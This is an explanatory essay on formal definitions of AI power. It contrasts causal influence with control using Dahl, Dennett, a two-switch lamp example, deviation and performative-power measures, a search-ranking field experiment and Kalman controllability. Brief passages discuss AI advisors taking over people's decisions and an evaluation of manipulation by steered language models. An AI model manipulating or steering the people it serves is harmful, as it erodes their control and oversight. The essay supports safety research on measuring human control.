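# Telling causal influence from control in formal definitions of AI power

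## Influence, control and a test case with two switches

Formal measures of AI power are mathematical definitions of whether, or how far, an artificial intelligence (AI) system can change or steer what happens around it. Their results are either a number or a yes or no. They come from causal modelling, control engineering, information theory and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by collecting rewards. AI safety researchers want these measures to judge how dangerous a system might be, discourage a system in training from gaining power it does not need, and check how much say the people around it keep.

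All of these uses face the difficulty that a system can change a great deal without aiming at any of it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can lose control without AI taking it. For example, judges and editors lose some control over their own work when fake evidence made with AI floods the courts and fake papers flood research journals. "Power" might refer to a measure of every change a system causes or to a measure of steering, and the AI in these cases would score high on the first and low on the second.

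The published terms do little to distinguish influence from control. Chin and colleagues complain that even long discussions of AI "loss of control" often leave control undefined. The older definitions they collect differ widely, and include a commander's authority over other units, the process by which managers get their staff to carry out a strategy, and an engineer's manipulation of an input to get the desired output. The blogger tsvibt (2022), who is working on a theory of what determines where a mind pushes the world, admits to having no definition of control and wonders whether "influence" would be the better word. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in a post on agency and causality, include "power" among their measures of influence. Oberman's *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) deliberately gives "power" two meanings. A person's power is what that person can still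 guarantee, whatever an AI advisor tells them, and the advisor's power is how far its messages can move events from the course the person would have taken anyway.

### Dahl on power, Dennett on control

The idea of power as influence goes back to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who argued in *The Concept of Power* (1957) that one person, A, has power over another, B, insofar as A can make B act differently from how B would have acted without A. Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. They do, but nobody would say he had power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who diverts the traffic from its usual route does have power over it.

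Dahl measures A's power over B as M = p₁ − p₂, where p₁ is the probability that B responds in a certain way if A performs some act, and p₂ is the probability of the same response if A does not. Suppose a student has one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If a polite request from Dahl does not change that chance, M = 0. If a threat to fail the student raises it to 99 in a hundred, M = 0.98.

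Dahl points out that the formula doesn't refer to A's intentions. M can even be negative. In his example, a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, and the request reliably sends the boy off swimming when he would otherwise have stayed in. The father strongly affects what his son does but gets the opposite of what he asked for. A father who noticed this pattern could exploit it, which suggests that knowledge plays some part in turning influence into control. Dahl uses "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably in the essay, but grants that other purposes require distinguishing them.

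The other reading is based on a definition from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Elbow Room* (1984). *What does “Meaningful Human Control” mean?*, a training card for AI teams at the UK Ministry of Defence, quotes Dennett as saying that A controls B if and only if A "can drive B into whichever of B's normal range of states A wants". The card splits this into an intention about B's state and an ability to bring that state about. It also adds a knowledge condition, under which a user who does not know that a machine has an off switch does not control the machine, even if a better-informed user would.

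Dahl requires only one changed response, whereas Dennett requires that A be able to put B into any of its normal states and have a preference among them. Dennett (2019) later wrote in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* that "Causation and control are not the same thing", using remote control and ballistic trajectories as examples. A gunner causes the whole flight of a shell but cannot correct it after firing, whereas the pilot of a radio-controlled aircraft can keep correcting its course. Control also does not require command over every cause. Wheeler takes this point from Dennett in *Autonomy* and illustrates it with a footballer who cannot control the wind but scores from a free kick by allowing for it, perhaps even using it.

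Because Dennett's definition uses "can", someone who could steer but never touches the wheel still satisfies it. Engineers usually mean the steering itself. Winning's *Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control* quotes a textbook definition of a control system as components that can achieve a desired response despite external disturbances.

### Four questions

These differences yield four questions to put to any definition of power, influence or control. Which of them does its score answer?

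1. Could the system's actions change the outcome?
2. Could the system bring about whichever outcome it, or someone else, chose?
3. Does the system in fact hold the outcome to a target despite disturbances?
4. Does it do so because the outcome serves its own goal?

A system has causal influence over an outcome if a different action by the system would have changed the outcome or its probability. Control also requires bringing the outcome to a target and keeping it there. A system may be able to do this without doing it, and may do it for different motives, so ability, exercise and motive are separate questions. A disturbance is anything other than the system's own action that changes the outcome.

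A system can exercise control without being able to reach a chosen target, or have that ability without exercising it. A thermostat whose dial has jammed at 20 degrees controls the room's temperature by holding it at 20, but it can't bring about any other temperature. A driver who could take any road but stays parked has the ability and doesn't exercise it.

Control also requires that the system itself bring about its success. Oberman says any measure of power should track "steering, not luck". Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they exclude goals that are a foregone conclusion. By this definition, humanity does not control the sunrise by wishing for it, and a lottery winner did not control the draw.

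Motive is the hardest of the four to establish. MacDermott and colleagues explain it with a man who turns on his sprinkler because water makes the grass green. If the grass did not need water, he probably would not water it. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) describes a person's control over their actions in similar terms. Without the intention, the person would not have acted, and with the same intention in other similar circumstances, they would have acted again. Steady behaviour alone does not show a motive. Winning notes that a researcher may call the set-point of a feedback system its "goal", although a causal tendency to move towards that value is enough to explain how the system works.

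### The lamp on the stairs

Dahl doubted that anyone could compare amounts of power across different kinds of outcome. He could get each of ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying. He thought no one could say who had more power without first treating the two cases as comparable. Using a small example with a single outcome avoids this problem and makes it possible to compare very different definitions.

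Picture a staircase with one lamp and two switches, W and D, each of which can stand at 0 or 1. The lamp is lit exactly when the switches differ. Someone else sets W by tossing a fair coin. Then a device sets D. Four devices take turns at the job:

- The stuck device has a switch that has jammed at 0. It has no other action, so the lamp simply follows W.
- The flipper tosses a fair coin of its own, without seeing W. The lamp is lit half the time.
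- The keeper sees W and sets D to the opposite position. Its reward is 1 when the lamp is lit and 0 when it is dark, and the lamp is always lit.
- The copier sees W and sets D to the same position. Its reward is 1 when the switches match and 0 when they do not. The lamp plays no part in the reward, and it is always dark.

The keeper and the copier have the same equipment. Both can read W and both can put D in either position; they differ only in what earns them a reward. For each device, the four questions have these answers:

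| Device | Could its actions change the lamp? | Could it bring about whichever state someone chose? | Does it hold the lamp to one state, whatever W does? | Does it act for the sake of the lamp's state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | No, it has only one action | No | No, the lamp follows W | No |
| Flipper | Yes | No, it cannot see W | No | No |
| Keeper | Yes | Yes | Yes, lit | Yes |
| Copier | Yes | Yes | Yes, dark | No |

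If a passer-by forced the jammed switch to 1, the lamp would change, so the position of D matters. But the stuck device has no alternative. MacDermott and colleagues treat the freedom to choose among options as separate from influence. They remark that the man with the sprinkler would lose his agency if the sprinkler broke, at least in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass.

The flipper has influence without control. Whatever W's position, the other position of D would have reversed the lamp, so in every round the flipper's action matters exactly as much as the keeper's. But the flipper acts without knowing W's position, like the user who does not know about the off switch, so nobody could use it to get the lamp state they wanted.

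The copier is the hardest case. Anyone who watched only the lamp would find it as steady as the keeper's, and could take "dark" to be the copier's target. The table's "yes" for holding uses that observer's sense of the word. Yet the copier would set its switch the same way if there were no lamp on the stairs. The darkness is a side effect, meaning a change that a system causes but that plays no part in achieving its goal. The copier steers towards matching the switches, and with this wiring they match exactly when the lamp is dark. Nobody could tell from a log, even one of a million rounds, whether the copier's goal was matching switches or a dark lamp.

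So we have to specify the outcome before asking who controls it. tsvibt makes a related point with a furnace set to 90 degrees Fahrenheit and a window air conditioner running against it. The room still gets hot, so the air conditioner has almost no power over the temperature, though it makes the furnace work noticeably harder.

### Causal models and interventions

Telling a goal from its side effect takes a model of what would happen if things were different. A structural causal model provides one by writing each variable as a function of its direct causes and independent noise. The lamp needs three lines:

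- W = the result of a fair coin toss
- D = 0 for the stuck device, a second coin toss for the flipper, 1 − W for the keeper, W for the copier
- L = 1 (lit) if W and D differ, and 0 (dark) if they agree

An intervention sets a variable from outside and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The intervention do(D = 1) replaces the line for D with D = 1, and we then recompute the lamp's state. Intervening can give a different result from observing. Whenever the keeper's switch is at 1, W is 0 and the lamp is lit, so the probability of light given that one *sees* D = 1 is 1. If someone *forces* D to 1, W is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the probability of light is ½.

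Dahl wrote his formula with ordinary conditional probabilities and deliberately avoided the question of whether power is a kind of causation. Reading the formula causally is not enough to make it work for the lamp. If the act is "setting D to 1", then M = ½ − ½ = 0, although moving D always reverses the lamp. The effects cancel because raising D lights the lamp when W is 0 (M = 1) and puts it out when W is 1 (M = −1). If the act is instead the keeper's whole way of operating, compared with leaving D at 0, then M = 1 − ½ = ½. The same comparison gives −½ for the copier, which is Dahl's negative power, and 0 for the flipper. M therefore depends on what one counts as the act. Culp, in a partly abandoned attempt to extend Dahl's formula to systems with many actors, lists an ambiguity of this kind among its structural limits.

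MacDermott and colleagues distinguish interventions by whether the system can adapt to them. If somebody forced the lamp dark for one round after the keeper had learned its rule, the rule would not change. Suppose instead that an electrician rewired the stairs so that the lamp is lit when the switches agree, and let the devices learn again from their rewards. The keeper would then begin to copy W. The copier would keep copying W, so its lamp would now always be lit.

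### Policies and Markov decision processes

A policy is a rule that determines what a system does given what it observes. A device that sees W has four deterministic policies: always 0, always 1, copy W, and oppose W. A device that cannot see W has only the two constant policies and random mixtures of them. The lamp is lit when D and W differ, so if this device sets D to 1 with probability q, the lamp is lit with probability ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½ for every q. The flipper's "no" under choosing an outcome therefore does not depend on its coin, since no policy available to it would have done better.

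Several later measures require the lamp to run over many rounds, which is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. This consists of states, actions, rewards, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. For the lamp, a state records W's current position and whether the lamp is lit from the previous round. The action is the choice of D. The lamp is lit in the next state if W and D differed in the current one. A new coin toss sets W for the next state. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 in every round is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. The keeper gets this total from its lamp and the copier from its matches.

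The same framework can model much richer situations, such as Oberman's case of a person and an AI advisor. There, the state includes the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice, so a message sent today can change how much the person follows tomorrow's message.

### Entropy, mutual information and total variation distance

William Riker's *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964) compares Dahl's definition, which identifies power by changed behaviour, with a rival that defines power as the ability to restrict outcomes. Under the rival definition, someone who cannot narrow the range of what may happen has no control over the future, so the flipper has no power, while the keeper and the copier have a great deal.

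Entropy measures how wide the range is. It is the average number of bits needed to report which value a variable took, and for values with probabilities p it equals the sum of p × log₂(1/p). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. The lamp therefore has 1 bit of entropy under the stuck device and the flipper, and 0 under the keeper and the copier.

Mutual information is the average number of bits that knowing one variable provides about another. It equals the entropy of the second variable minus the entropy that remains once the first is known. With the stuck device, knowing W is enough to know the lamp's state, so their mutual information is 1 bit. With the flipper, knowing only W or only D provides no information about the lamp, but once W is known, learning D provides the full bit. The keeper's lamp never varies, so the mutual information between the keeper's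 switch and the lamp is 0, even though the keeper decides the outcome every time. Mutual information is also symmetric, so it cannot show which variable drives the other.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and it runs from 0 to 1. The lamp is certain to be lit under the keeper and is lit half the time under the flipper, so the distance between them is ½. The distance between the keeper and the copier is 1. The distance between the stuck device and the flipper is 0 for the lamp alone, because both leave it lit half the time. It rises to ½ for W and the lamp together, because the event "the lamp is lit exactly when W is 1" has probability 1 under the stuck device and ½ under the flipper. Oberman similarly measures the distance on the action and the resulting state together. His smallest example has a single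 state, so a distance between states alone would stay at 0 however completely the advisor took over the person's decisions.

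## Measures of causal influence

Dahl's formula covers a single response. Total variation distance lets an analyst compare whole futures with and without a system and measure how much the system could make them differ. Oberman defines an AI advisor's power this way and describes Dahl's definition as the same idea in prose.

### Distance from a default future

Oberman's formula is

Dev(x) = max over σ of TV(f_σ, f₀)

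where TV is the total variation distance, x is the current state, σ is a policy the advisor might follow, f_σ is the future under that policy, and f₀ is the default future, in which the person carries on without the advisor. Each future is a distribution over pairs of a state and an action. It records what share of the time the process spends in each state and what the person does there, and it gives less weight to later rounds.

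To calculate the score, an analyst needs a model of how the world responds, a description of the default, the set of policies open to the system and a discount factor. The score ranges from 0, when nothing the system could do would make any difference, to 1, when some policy would lead to a future with no overlap with the default. In Oberman's model of reliance on advice, advice that a person follows a tenth of the time cannot move that person by more than 0.1 in a single round.

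The formula does not include a target. It selects the policy that changes the future most, in any direction, whether or not the system aims for that future or can identify the policy that leads to it.

### Mutual information between action and next state

A robot in training needs a score that it can estimate at every moment from its own experience. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, start from the fact that a robot arm can move an object on a table only when it can touch it. Most of the arm's early experience therefore teaches it nothing about the object. Their measure, "causal action influence", picks out the moments that matter:

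C(s) = I(S′; A | S = s) = average over actions a of KL( P(S′ | s, a), P(S′ | s) )

Here s is the current state, A is the action and S′ is the next state of one chosen thing, such as the object's position. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. For each action, the analyst predicts where the object will be next and compares this with the prediction made without knowing the action. The average of these differences is the mutual information between action and next state in state s. The inputs are a model of how the object responds, a division of the world into separate things, and a distribution over actions. The result is in bits and is 0 exactly when the action makes no difference to the object's next state.

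Seitzer and colleagues draw the actions uniformly at random instead of using the robot's actual policy. The measure would be 0 for a policy that always took the same action in a given state, however much depended on that action, because observing it would add no information. They prove that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability gives the same answer about whether influence is present, though the number of bits can differ.

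They call the agent "in control" of the object whenever this dependence exists, and compare the idea to notions of controllability in control theory. In the terms used here, it is only causal influence, because dependence requires just two actions with different consequences. Suppose a loose wire left the lamp on the stairs lit with probability 0.5 when D is 0 and 0.6 when D is 1. The mutual information would be about 0.007 bits, which is enough to meet the definition, yet even the best choice of D would leave the lamp dark in 40% of rounds. In practice the researchers apply a threshold that could exclude such a weak effect, but a higher threshold only requires more influence, not the ability to get a desired outcome.

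In a similar example from the paper, an arm close to an object moves away from it, and the object stays where it was. The measure still counts the arm as influencing the object's position, because a different movement would have pushed the object. Seitzer and colleagues accept this result and conclude that their method can identify when the agent has influence, but not which of its actions were causes.

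The measure detected influence well in two simulated tasks. In one, an agent slides an object by bumping into it, and in the other, a robot arm picks an object up. The measure's average precision, a score with a maximum of 1, was 0.98 on the first task and 0.96 on the second. A detector that registered physical contact scored 0.78 and 0.77. Contact is a poor substitute because an arm that could reach the object in the next step has influence before it touches anything.

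They then trained a simulated arm with the influence score as its only reward. After 2,000 episodes, it had learned to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air. The reward favoured no position of the object over any other, although this behaviour looks like control and a held object is easier to put somewhere. The arm probably learned to hold the object because almost any arm movement then shifts it, which keeps the score high. When the researchers added the score as a bonus to an ordinary task reward, the arm reached a 60% success rate four times faster than without the bonus. In those runs, the task reward set the target, and the influence score helped the arm find states from which it could reach the target.

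### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, wanted a measure for competition authorities, which struggle to define the market in which a video site or search engine competes. They build on the study of "performative" predictions, which change the thing they predict. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, gives the example of a traffic service whose published forecasts alter the routes that drivers take. The performative power of a firm is

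P = max over f of the average over users u of E[ dist(z(u), z_f(u)) ]

where f is an action open to the firm, such as a new ranking algorithm, z(u) is the user's current data, and z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took that action. E stands for the expected value. The analyst chooses the users, the firm's possible actions, the data to record and the distance function. For a video platform, the users might be viewers, the data their hours spent on radical content, and the distance the difference in hours. The score then comes out in hours per viewer. Because the formula takes the largest effect of any action, measuring the effect of a single action is enough to give a lower bound.

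Hardt and colleagues describe performative power as a firm's ability to "steer" its users, but an investigator can measure it without knowing the firm's objective or whether the firm achieves it. That makes the measure practical, but it also means that the score can't show control. Their main theorem compares a firm that fits its predictions to past data with one that chooses them partly for how they will change people's behaviour. The second strategy reduces the firm's loss by at most 4LP, where L is how sharply the loss responds to changes in the data and P is the firm's performative power. A firm with little performative power therefore has little to gain from steering. A firm with a lot of it may also gain nothing, since the changes it can cause may not be the ones it wants.

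Summaries can easily omit this limit. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, states that firms with high performative power can steer people towards more profitable outcomes. Supporting that claim would require knowing which outcomes the firm can reach. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026) addresses a question closer to this one. In its model, a platform chooses which users observe which others and aims for a particular amount of collective action. Making "high-type" users more visible increases the amount, and making "low-type" users more visible reduces it, so the two extremes are the limits of what the platform can bring about.

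### The search experiment

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured performative power on real searches. They modelled their study on the European Commission's case against Google for pushing rival price-comparison services down its results and displaying its own in a prominent box. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024.

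The researchers had no access to Google's algorithm, so they rearranged the results in the user's browser. Volunteers installed a Chrome extension that hid each results page for about 40 milliseconds and picked an arrangement at random before showing it. Some searches kept the original arrangement. In others the extension swapped two of the top three results, hid the shopping boxes (sometimes along with the advertisements), or hid both and swapped the first two results. It recorded the position of each click but not the search terms or the site visited. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 people produced 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after data cleaning. The researchers ignored each person's first four days in case taking part had changed how people searched.

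Google's first result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% one position lower, a loss of 44% of its clicks. It lost more than half when it dropped two positions. On searches where Google would normally show a shopping box, the result lost 66% of its clicks when a one-position drop was combined with advertisements and boxes. Whichever result was first got the most clicks on average, although Google's own first choice got more clicks there than other results did.

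The researchers had personally contacted the volunteers, so the exact effect sizes may not hold for all users. But the Commission's own analysis found a similar effect for a two-place drop in the UK. The effect appeared even larger for Bing, the other search engine in the study, but that estimate is based on only about 600 searches.

These figures are a lower bound because performative power averages the size of each change, whatever its direction, while an experimenter can only compare average click rates. Each search can show only one arrangement, so the comparison has to be between groups of searches. If a new arrangement gained a site some clicks and lost it as many others, the rates would match and the comparison would miss the effect. The same problem matters for the lamp.

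Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also work out what such effects could mean for a single site. If 80% of a price-comparison site's visitors came from Google, and 70% of those arrived while it ranked in the top two, Google could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic. This is strong evidence of influence, but the experiment didn't test whether Google could bring the traffic to a chosen level and keep it there while rivals advertised and demand changed.

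Later field studies have found large effects without establishing, or needing to establish, that anyone intended them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports on a campaign that altered at most one in 400 of the videos a platform recommended. During the campaign week, total use rose by about 2% and night-time use by nearly 15%, and the recommender system adapted to the intervention. Zhang and Cui (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, found that Google's AI summaries raised daily comments by 12.0% in Reddit communities the summaries could draw on, relative to communities that Google excludes from them. A later conversational version largely removed the gains for content based on personal experience.

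*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compared "steered" and "non-steered" versions of an AI with a set of flip cards. On public policy questions, both versions changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did, with no significant difference between them. On financial questions, the steered version strengthened existing beliefs in more people, but the two versions did equally well at reversing beliefs and getting people to commit money. On most of these outcomes, an observer could not tell from the size of the effect which version people had used.

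### What the lamp's devices score

In a single round on the stairs with W known, moving D from 0 to 1 always reverses the lamp, so the distance between the two futures is 1 whichever device is installed. Causal action influence is 1 bit for every device if the analyst treats both positions as equally likely. Performative power, with rounds in place of users, is also 1 if a change in the lamp counts as a distance of 1 and the possible actions include reversing the switch.

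If the analyst averages over W first, the distance and the mutual information are both 0, because D's opposite effects cancel, as they did in Dahl's formula and could in the search experiment. The four devices get the same score whether or not the analyst averages first.

The stuck device scores 1 only because the analyst moved the switch for it. If we count only the positions a device can set itself, the stuck device scores 0 and the others still score 1. The flipper keeps its score of 1 because the calculation treats W as known, whether or not the device can see it.

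Another version does distinguish the flipper from the keeper. It takes a switch left at 0 as the default, gives each device its best policy, and measures only how often the lamp is lit. A device that reads W can change this from half the time to always or never,
which moves the distribution by ½, while a device that can't read W cannot move it at all.

| Comparison | Stuck | Flipper | Keeper | Copier |
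|---|---|---|---|---|
| D at 0 against D at 1, W known | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D at 0 against D at 1, averaged over W | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only positions the device can set, W known | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best policy against a switch left at 0, lamp alone | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |

The measure in the last row partly addresses the second question, whether a device could bring about a chosen outcome, because it allows policies that react to W and ignores changes that cancel out. None of the measures in the table distinguishes the keeper from the copier. MacDermott and colleagues list performative power as a measure of influence and treat acting for reasons as a separate dimension of agency.

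### The choice of default

A common objection to measuring deviation from a default is that someone has to choose the default, and in the stairs example that choice changes the score. Suppose that, without any device, a passer-by would toss a coin to set D. With W known, the lamp would then be lit half the time. A device could at most make the lamp's state certain, so the maximum distance is ½ instead of 1. Even the stuck device now scores ½, although it has no choice over D, because replacing the coin toss with a jammed switch makes the lamp's state certain.

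Oberman replies that the default can be observed when a system is first deployed, because it is how the person acts without the system. This is a good answer at that point, but he grants that it weakens later, because people lose skills they stop using and the measure still compares them with how they were at the start. Turning the system off may not restore the default either. *Platform-Induced Coordination* cites a 2023 field experiment in which X's feed algorithm shifted users' political opinions in a conservative direction, and the shift persisted after the algorithm was switched off.

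Seitzer and colleagues compare the agent's possible actions with one another rather than with a default. They argue that a "normal" outcome is hard to compute when it depends on what everyone else would do, and that some agents have no action that amounts to doing nothing. The analyst must still choose how much weight to give each action. If the analyst assumed that D was 1 in nine rounds out of ten, the lamp's score would fall from 1 bit to 0.47 bits.

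Hardt and colleagues use the firm's present conduct as the reference, which is at least observable, but the score still depends heavily on which alternative actions are listed. In their model of two firms offering interchangeable services, each firm's performative power is exactly 0 at equilibrium, provided the list leaves out actions that would lose the firm money. A regulator who included loss-making actions could get a different answer. None of these replies removes the need to choose a default and a list of actions, so a score of this kind means little unless both are reported with it.

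### Wrecking and directing

The other objection is that these measures score wrecking something as highly as directing it. A fifth device on the stairs that could only smash the bulb would, compared with a switch left at 0, take the lamp from lit half the time to never lit, a distance of ½. The keeper's best score on the same comparison is also ½, although the keeper could produce either light or darkness in any round.

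Oberman accepts that his measure counts destruction as power and argues that a measure of threat should. Someone deciding whether to connect an AI system to a power grid needs to know how much disruption it could cause, and a system that could only cause blackouts would still be dangerous. His measure of the person's own power does not count destruction, because it tracks only what the person can secure. His argument is sound for a threat measure, but it gives no reason to interpret a high score as an ability to direct events.

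Total variation distance also does not measure how bad a change is. A 5% chance of a slightly late train and a 5% chance of a derailment are the same distance from a normal journey. Oberman replies that the distance still puts a loose limit on the possible loss, whatever the person values. For example, if a system diverts at most 5% of the probability in each round, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the discount factor is 0.9, the person can lose at most 5 out of a possible total of 10.

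Performative power lets the analyst account for severity in the distance function, for example by giving more weight to changes that harm users more. Hardt and colleagues still treat harm and power as separate concepts, and regard a high score as a reason to investigate a firm further. Even a distance function that captured harm perfectly would measure only how much damage a system could do, so the bulb-smasher could score very high despite being unable to turn on the light.

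## Controllability: which outcomes an input can bring about

In control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering machines and processes, a system is controllable if, for any two states, some sequence of inputs takes it from the first to the second. This is a much stronger requirement than causal influence. A device that can only smash a lamp's bulb has causal influence over the lamp because it can make the lamp dark, but it doesn't make the lamp controllable because it can never light it again.

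The concept comes from the engineer Rudolf Kalman's *On the General Theory of Control Systems*. He wanted to know which properties of an unalterable "plant", the engineers' term for the thing to be controlled, limit what anyone can do with it. His examples of plants are a car, an aeroplane and a chemical reactor. His definition requires only that inputs can bring the plant from any state to the zero state in finite time. For all the linear examples below, this is equivalent to being able to bring it from any state to any other.

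### Kalman's rank condition

The standard model is

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

The state x is a list of n numbers and u is the input, here a single number. The matrix A describes how the state would change without any input, and B describes how the input enters. If the system starts with every number at zero, the first few states are

- x(1) = B u(0)
- x(2) = AB u(0) + B u(1)
- x(3) = A²B u(0) + AB u(1) + B u(2)

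Each extra step makes one more direction available. The reachable set after t steps, meaning all the states that some choice of inputs could produce, therefore consists of every sum of multiples of B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aᵗ⁻¹B. Boyd (2007), in *Controllability and state transfer*, a set of lecture slides, explains why this set stops growing. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, Aⁿ is a weighted sum of lower powers of A, so AⁿB adds no direction that the earlier terms did not already provide. Any state that the inputs can reach at all, they can reach in n steps. The system is therefore controllable exactly when

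rank [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] = n

where the rank is the number of independent directions among the columns. This is Kalman's rank condition. Starting from a state other than zero makes no difference to the test. Left alone, the system would drift to Aᵗx(0), so the inputs only have to make up the difference between that point and the target.

If the rank is less than n, some directions are uncontrollable. Chen, in *Controllable and Observable Subspaces*, shows how to rewrite the state in two parts. The input can bring the first part to any value, but neither the input nor the first part affects the second. In Boyd's example, a spring and a damper join two equal masses, and the input is the tension between them. The input can push the masses apart or pull them together, but it can't move their centre of mass, because a force between the masses doesn't change their total momentum.

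*Minimal driver sets on path and cycle graphs with arbitrary non-zero weights* (2021) lists several equivalent tests for controllability, including one that finds an uncontrollable direction directly. The system is uncontrollable if and only if some eigenvector v of the transpose of A is perpendicular to B. The weighted sum s = v·x then obeys s(t+1) = λs(t), where λ is the eigenvalue, whatever the inputs are.

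### Three systems with two states

Suppose the state is a pair of numbers and B = (1, 1), so each input adds the same amount to both. Three choices of A give very different results.

If A is the identity matrix, nothing changes without an input. AB is again (1, 1), so the rank is 1 and the system fails the test. Every input changes both numbers by the same amount, so it has causal influence over each, but their difference never changes. From (0, 0) the system can reach (5, 5) or (−3, −3), but not (1, 0). A measure of influence on the state as a whole could give this input a high score, even though the reachable set is only a line in the plane.

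Kalman gives essentially this example, in which one signal drives two identical processes. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) finds the same limit in a star-shaped network, where one hub drives several outer nodes: "we cannot independently control two subordinates if they share the same superior". The input can move any two outer nodes together but can't set the difference between them.

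Now let A = diag(1, 2), the matrix with 1 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The second number doubles at every step. AB is (1, 2), which points in a different direction from B, so the rank is 2 and the system is controllable. To get from (0, 0) to (1, 0), apply the inputs −1 and then 2. The first input takes the state to (−1, −1). The second number then doubles to −2, and adding 2 to both gives (1, 0). Because the second number doubles, the same two inputs can change the two numbers by different amounts.

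With A = diag(1, 1.01), the second number grows by only 1% at each step, but the rank is still 2. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, shows that a diagonal system with a single input acting on every number passes the test whenever its diagonal entries all differ, however slightly. But reaching (1, 0) in two steps now takes inputs of −100 and 101. The first input moves the state to (−100, −100), growth takes the second number to −101, and the second input adds 101 to both numbers, giving (1, 0).

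In general, if the second number grows by a fraction ε per step, the inputs are −1/ε and 1 + 1/ε. They become arbitrarily large as ε approaches 0, and at ε = 0 no inputs work. An analyst who measured the growth rate to within one percentage point could not tell whether the 1% system was controllable.

### Effort and the controllability Gramian

Kalman's condition "only gives a binary metric" (*Optimal Sensor and Actuator Placement in Complex Dynamical Networks*, 2013), so it gives the same result for the doubling system and the 1% system. Engineers compare them by effort, usually the sum of the squared inputs, which they often call "energy" even when it isn't physical energy. The sum is (−1)² + 2² = 5 for the doubling system and (−100)² + 101² = 20,201 for the 1% system, about 4,000 times as much.

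The controllability Gramian gives the least effort for every target at once. After t steps it is

W = BBᵀ + AB(AB)ᵀ + … + Aᵗ⁻¹B(Aᵗ⁻¹B)ᵀ

and the least effort needed to get from zero to a target z is zᵀW⁻¹z. For the doubling system after two steps, W has rows (2, 3) and (3, 5), and its inverse has rows (5, −3) and (−3, 2). The target (1, 0) picks out the top-left entry of the inverse, which is the 5 found above. The target (1, 1) costs 5 − 3 − 3 + 2 = 1.

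Reaching that second target also takes exactly 1 unit of energy in the 1% system, since an input of 0 followed by 1 reaches it. The 1% system is therefore hard to steer only in directions that move the two numbers apart. To summarise all directions in one figure, *Controllability scores of linear time-varying network systems* (2025) describes using the volume of the set of states that can be reached with at most one unit of energy. When the state consists of two numbers, this volume is an area equal to π times the square root of the determinant of W.

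| A | Rank | Inputs from (0, 0) to (1, 0) in two steps | Effort | Area reachable with one unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 | None exist | – | 0 |
| diag(1, 2) | 2 | −1, then 2 | 5 | 3.14 |
| diag(1, 1.01) | 2 | −100, then 101 | 20,201 | 0.0314 |

These figures depend on the deadline because, as Boyd notes, reaching a target more slowly takes less energy. If the 1% system has ten steps instead of two, the least effort for (1, 0) falls from 20,201 to about 123, because growth has more time to separate the two numbers. A score based on the Gramian therefore needs a stated time horizon. The Gramian is also used to calculate empowerment, which measures how many bits an agent's actions can transmit to future states.

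A system can pass the rank test and still be far from steerable in practice. Sun and Motter (2013), in *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control*, simulated random networks that a single driven node could control in theory. They counted an attempt as successful if the computed inputs brought the network to within a millionth of a unit of its target. The success rate was close to zero until they drove roughly a fifth of the nodes, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. With too few driven nodes, the Gramian is so close to having no inverse that tiny rounding errors ruin the computed inputs. More precise arithmetic helps little in large networks. The route to a target can also be extremely long even when the target is close, like the detour through (−100, −100).

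Real inputs are also limited, and Kalman considers an input that must stay between −1 and 1. If part of the system grows by itself, such inputs can bring it back to zero only from within a bounded region. In the doubling system, a second number of 1.5 becomes 3, and the strongest permitted input reduces that only to 2, so later inputs cannot bring it back to zero. The region extends to a distance of 1 from zero in the doubling system and 100 in the 1% system. The 1% system is harder to steer precisely, but a weak input can bring it back from farther away, so which system is "more controllable" depends on what the person steering needs to do.

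### Steering an output, and leaving the rest alone

Often only part of the state matters. Output controllability requires that the inputs can bring a chosen output y = Cx to any value, whatever happens to the rest of the state. The test has the same form as the one for the full state. According to *Optimal trajectory tracking* (2016), the matrix [CB, CAB, …, CAⁿ⁻¹B] must have as many independent rows as there are outputs.

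In the identity system, each number is a controllable output on its own, but their difference is not. An investigator who tested one number at a time would find that the input could set either to any value, and might wrongly conclude that it could set both at once. Similarly, evidence that an AI system can choose outcome X, and separately that it can choose outcome Y, does not show that it can choose X and Y together.

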